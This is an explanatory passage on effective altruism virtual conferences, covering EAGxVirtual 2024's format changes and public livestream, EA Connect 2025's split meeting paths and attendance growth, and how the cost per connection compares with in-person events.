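AllisonA and colleagues announced that the 2024 organisers had kept the career fair, renamed the organisation fair. The organisers replaced the 2023 ambassadors with a more structured mentorship programme, in which newcomers applied to be matched with experienced members. According to *Apply now to EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024), they also encouraged local groups to hold watch parties, as some had done on their own in 2023, and offered resources for running them.

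The public livestream was new, and *EAGxVirtual 2024* explains why the team tried it. Even though admission was free, people had written to ask whether they should attend. Some could not commit to a whole weekend, some felt unqualified or worried about taking someone else's place, and some had found past online events disappointing. A public stream let them watch the talks without deciding whether to attend.

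The same organisers had begun to doubt that one-on-one meetings were the right focus for a virtual conference with so many newcomers. They scheduled more than 100 sessions, a record for the event. Berezhnoi added that most people only watch talks live, despite the usual advice to prioritise meetings and watch the talks later. Taymon, a software engineer, commented that several attendees had booked meetings to ask how to get hired, but Taymon had not looked for a job in more than eight years and did not know where else to send them.

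When asked whether EA Connect, the event's 2025 successor, was just a rebranding, CEA (2025) replied that the format would be very similar but that it wanted a separate series. The biggest change was in who could request meetings with whom. CEA's *EA Connect 2025* (2025) describes two "paths". People previously accepted to an EA Global or EAGx could request meetings with attendees on either path, while newcomers could request them only with mentors but could message anyone.

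This is close to Scott Alexander's 2022 idea of an open conference with a restricted networking app, which Eli Nathan had opposed. Three years later, CEA decided the idea was worth testing, at least online.

CEA expected more than 1,500 newcomers and had recruited about 120 mentors. Giving every newcomer one 15-minute meeting would have taken each mentor more than three hours, and CEA warned that some people would miss out.

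EA Connect was the largest event CEA had ever run. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported that attendance at CEA's virtual events rose from 1,230 in 2024 to 2,630 in 2025. They classed these events as a way for people to explore EA, one step below in-person EAGx conferences, which they counted as active involvement. They did not say how many connections attendees made at EA Connect or what attendees did afterwards. In the comments, Rory Fenton, who had joined CEA a month earlier to build up its evaluation work, said that measuring its effect on careers and donations was a top priority.

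Connections remained a standard measure for in-person events. CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) gives a total of more than 155,000 since 2018. James Herbert, who led the team behind EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, reported 10 connections per attendee at a cost of €387 per attendee, or about €39 per connection. This is far below the $113 per connection of late 2022, so virtual events may have lost much of their price advantage. Herbert also counted 57 people who pledged to give part of their income to charity, a result that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the conference.

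CEA had considered running separate virtual events for newcomers and experienced members in 2026, but no announcement of an EA Connect 2026 has been found. In autumn 2026, CEA's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* listed nine upcoming conferences, the last in May 2027, and none was online.
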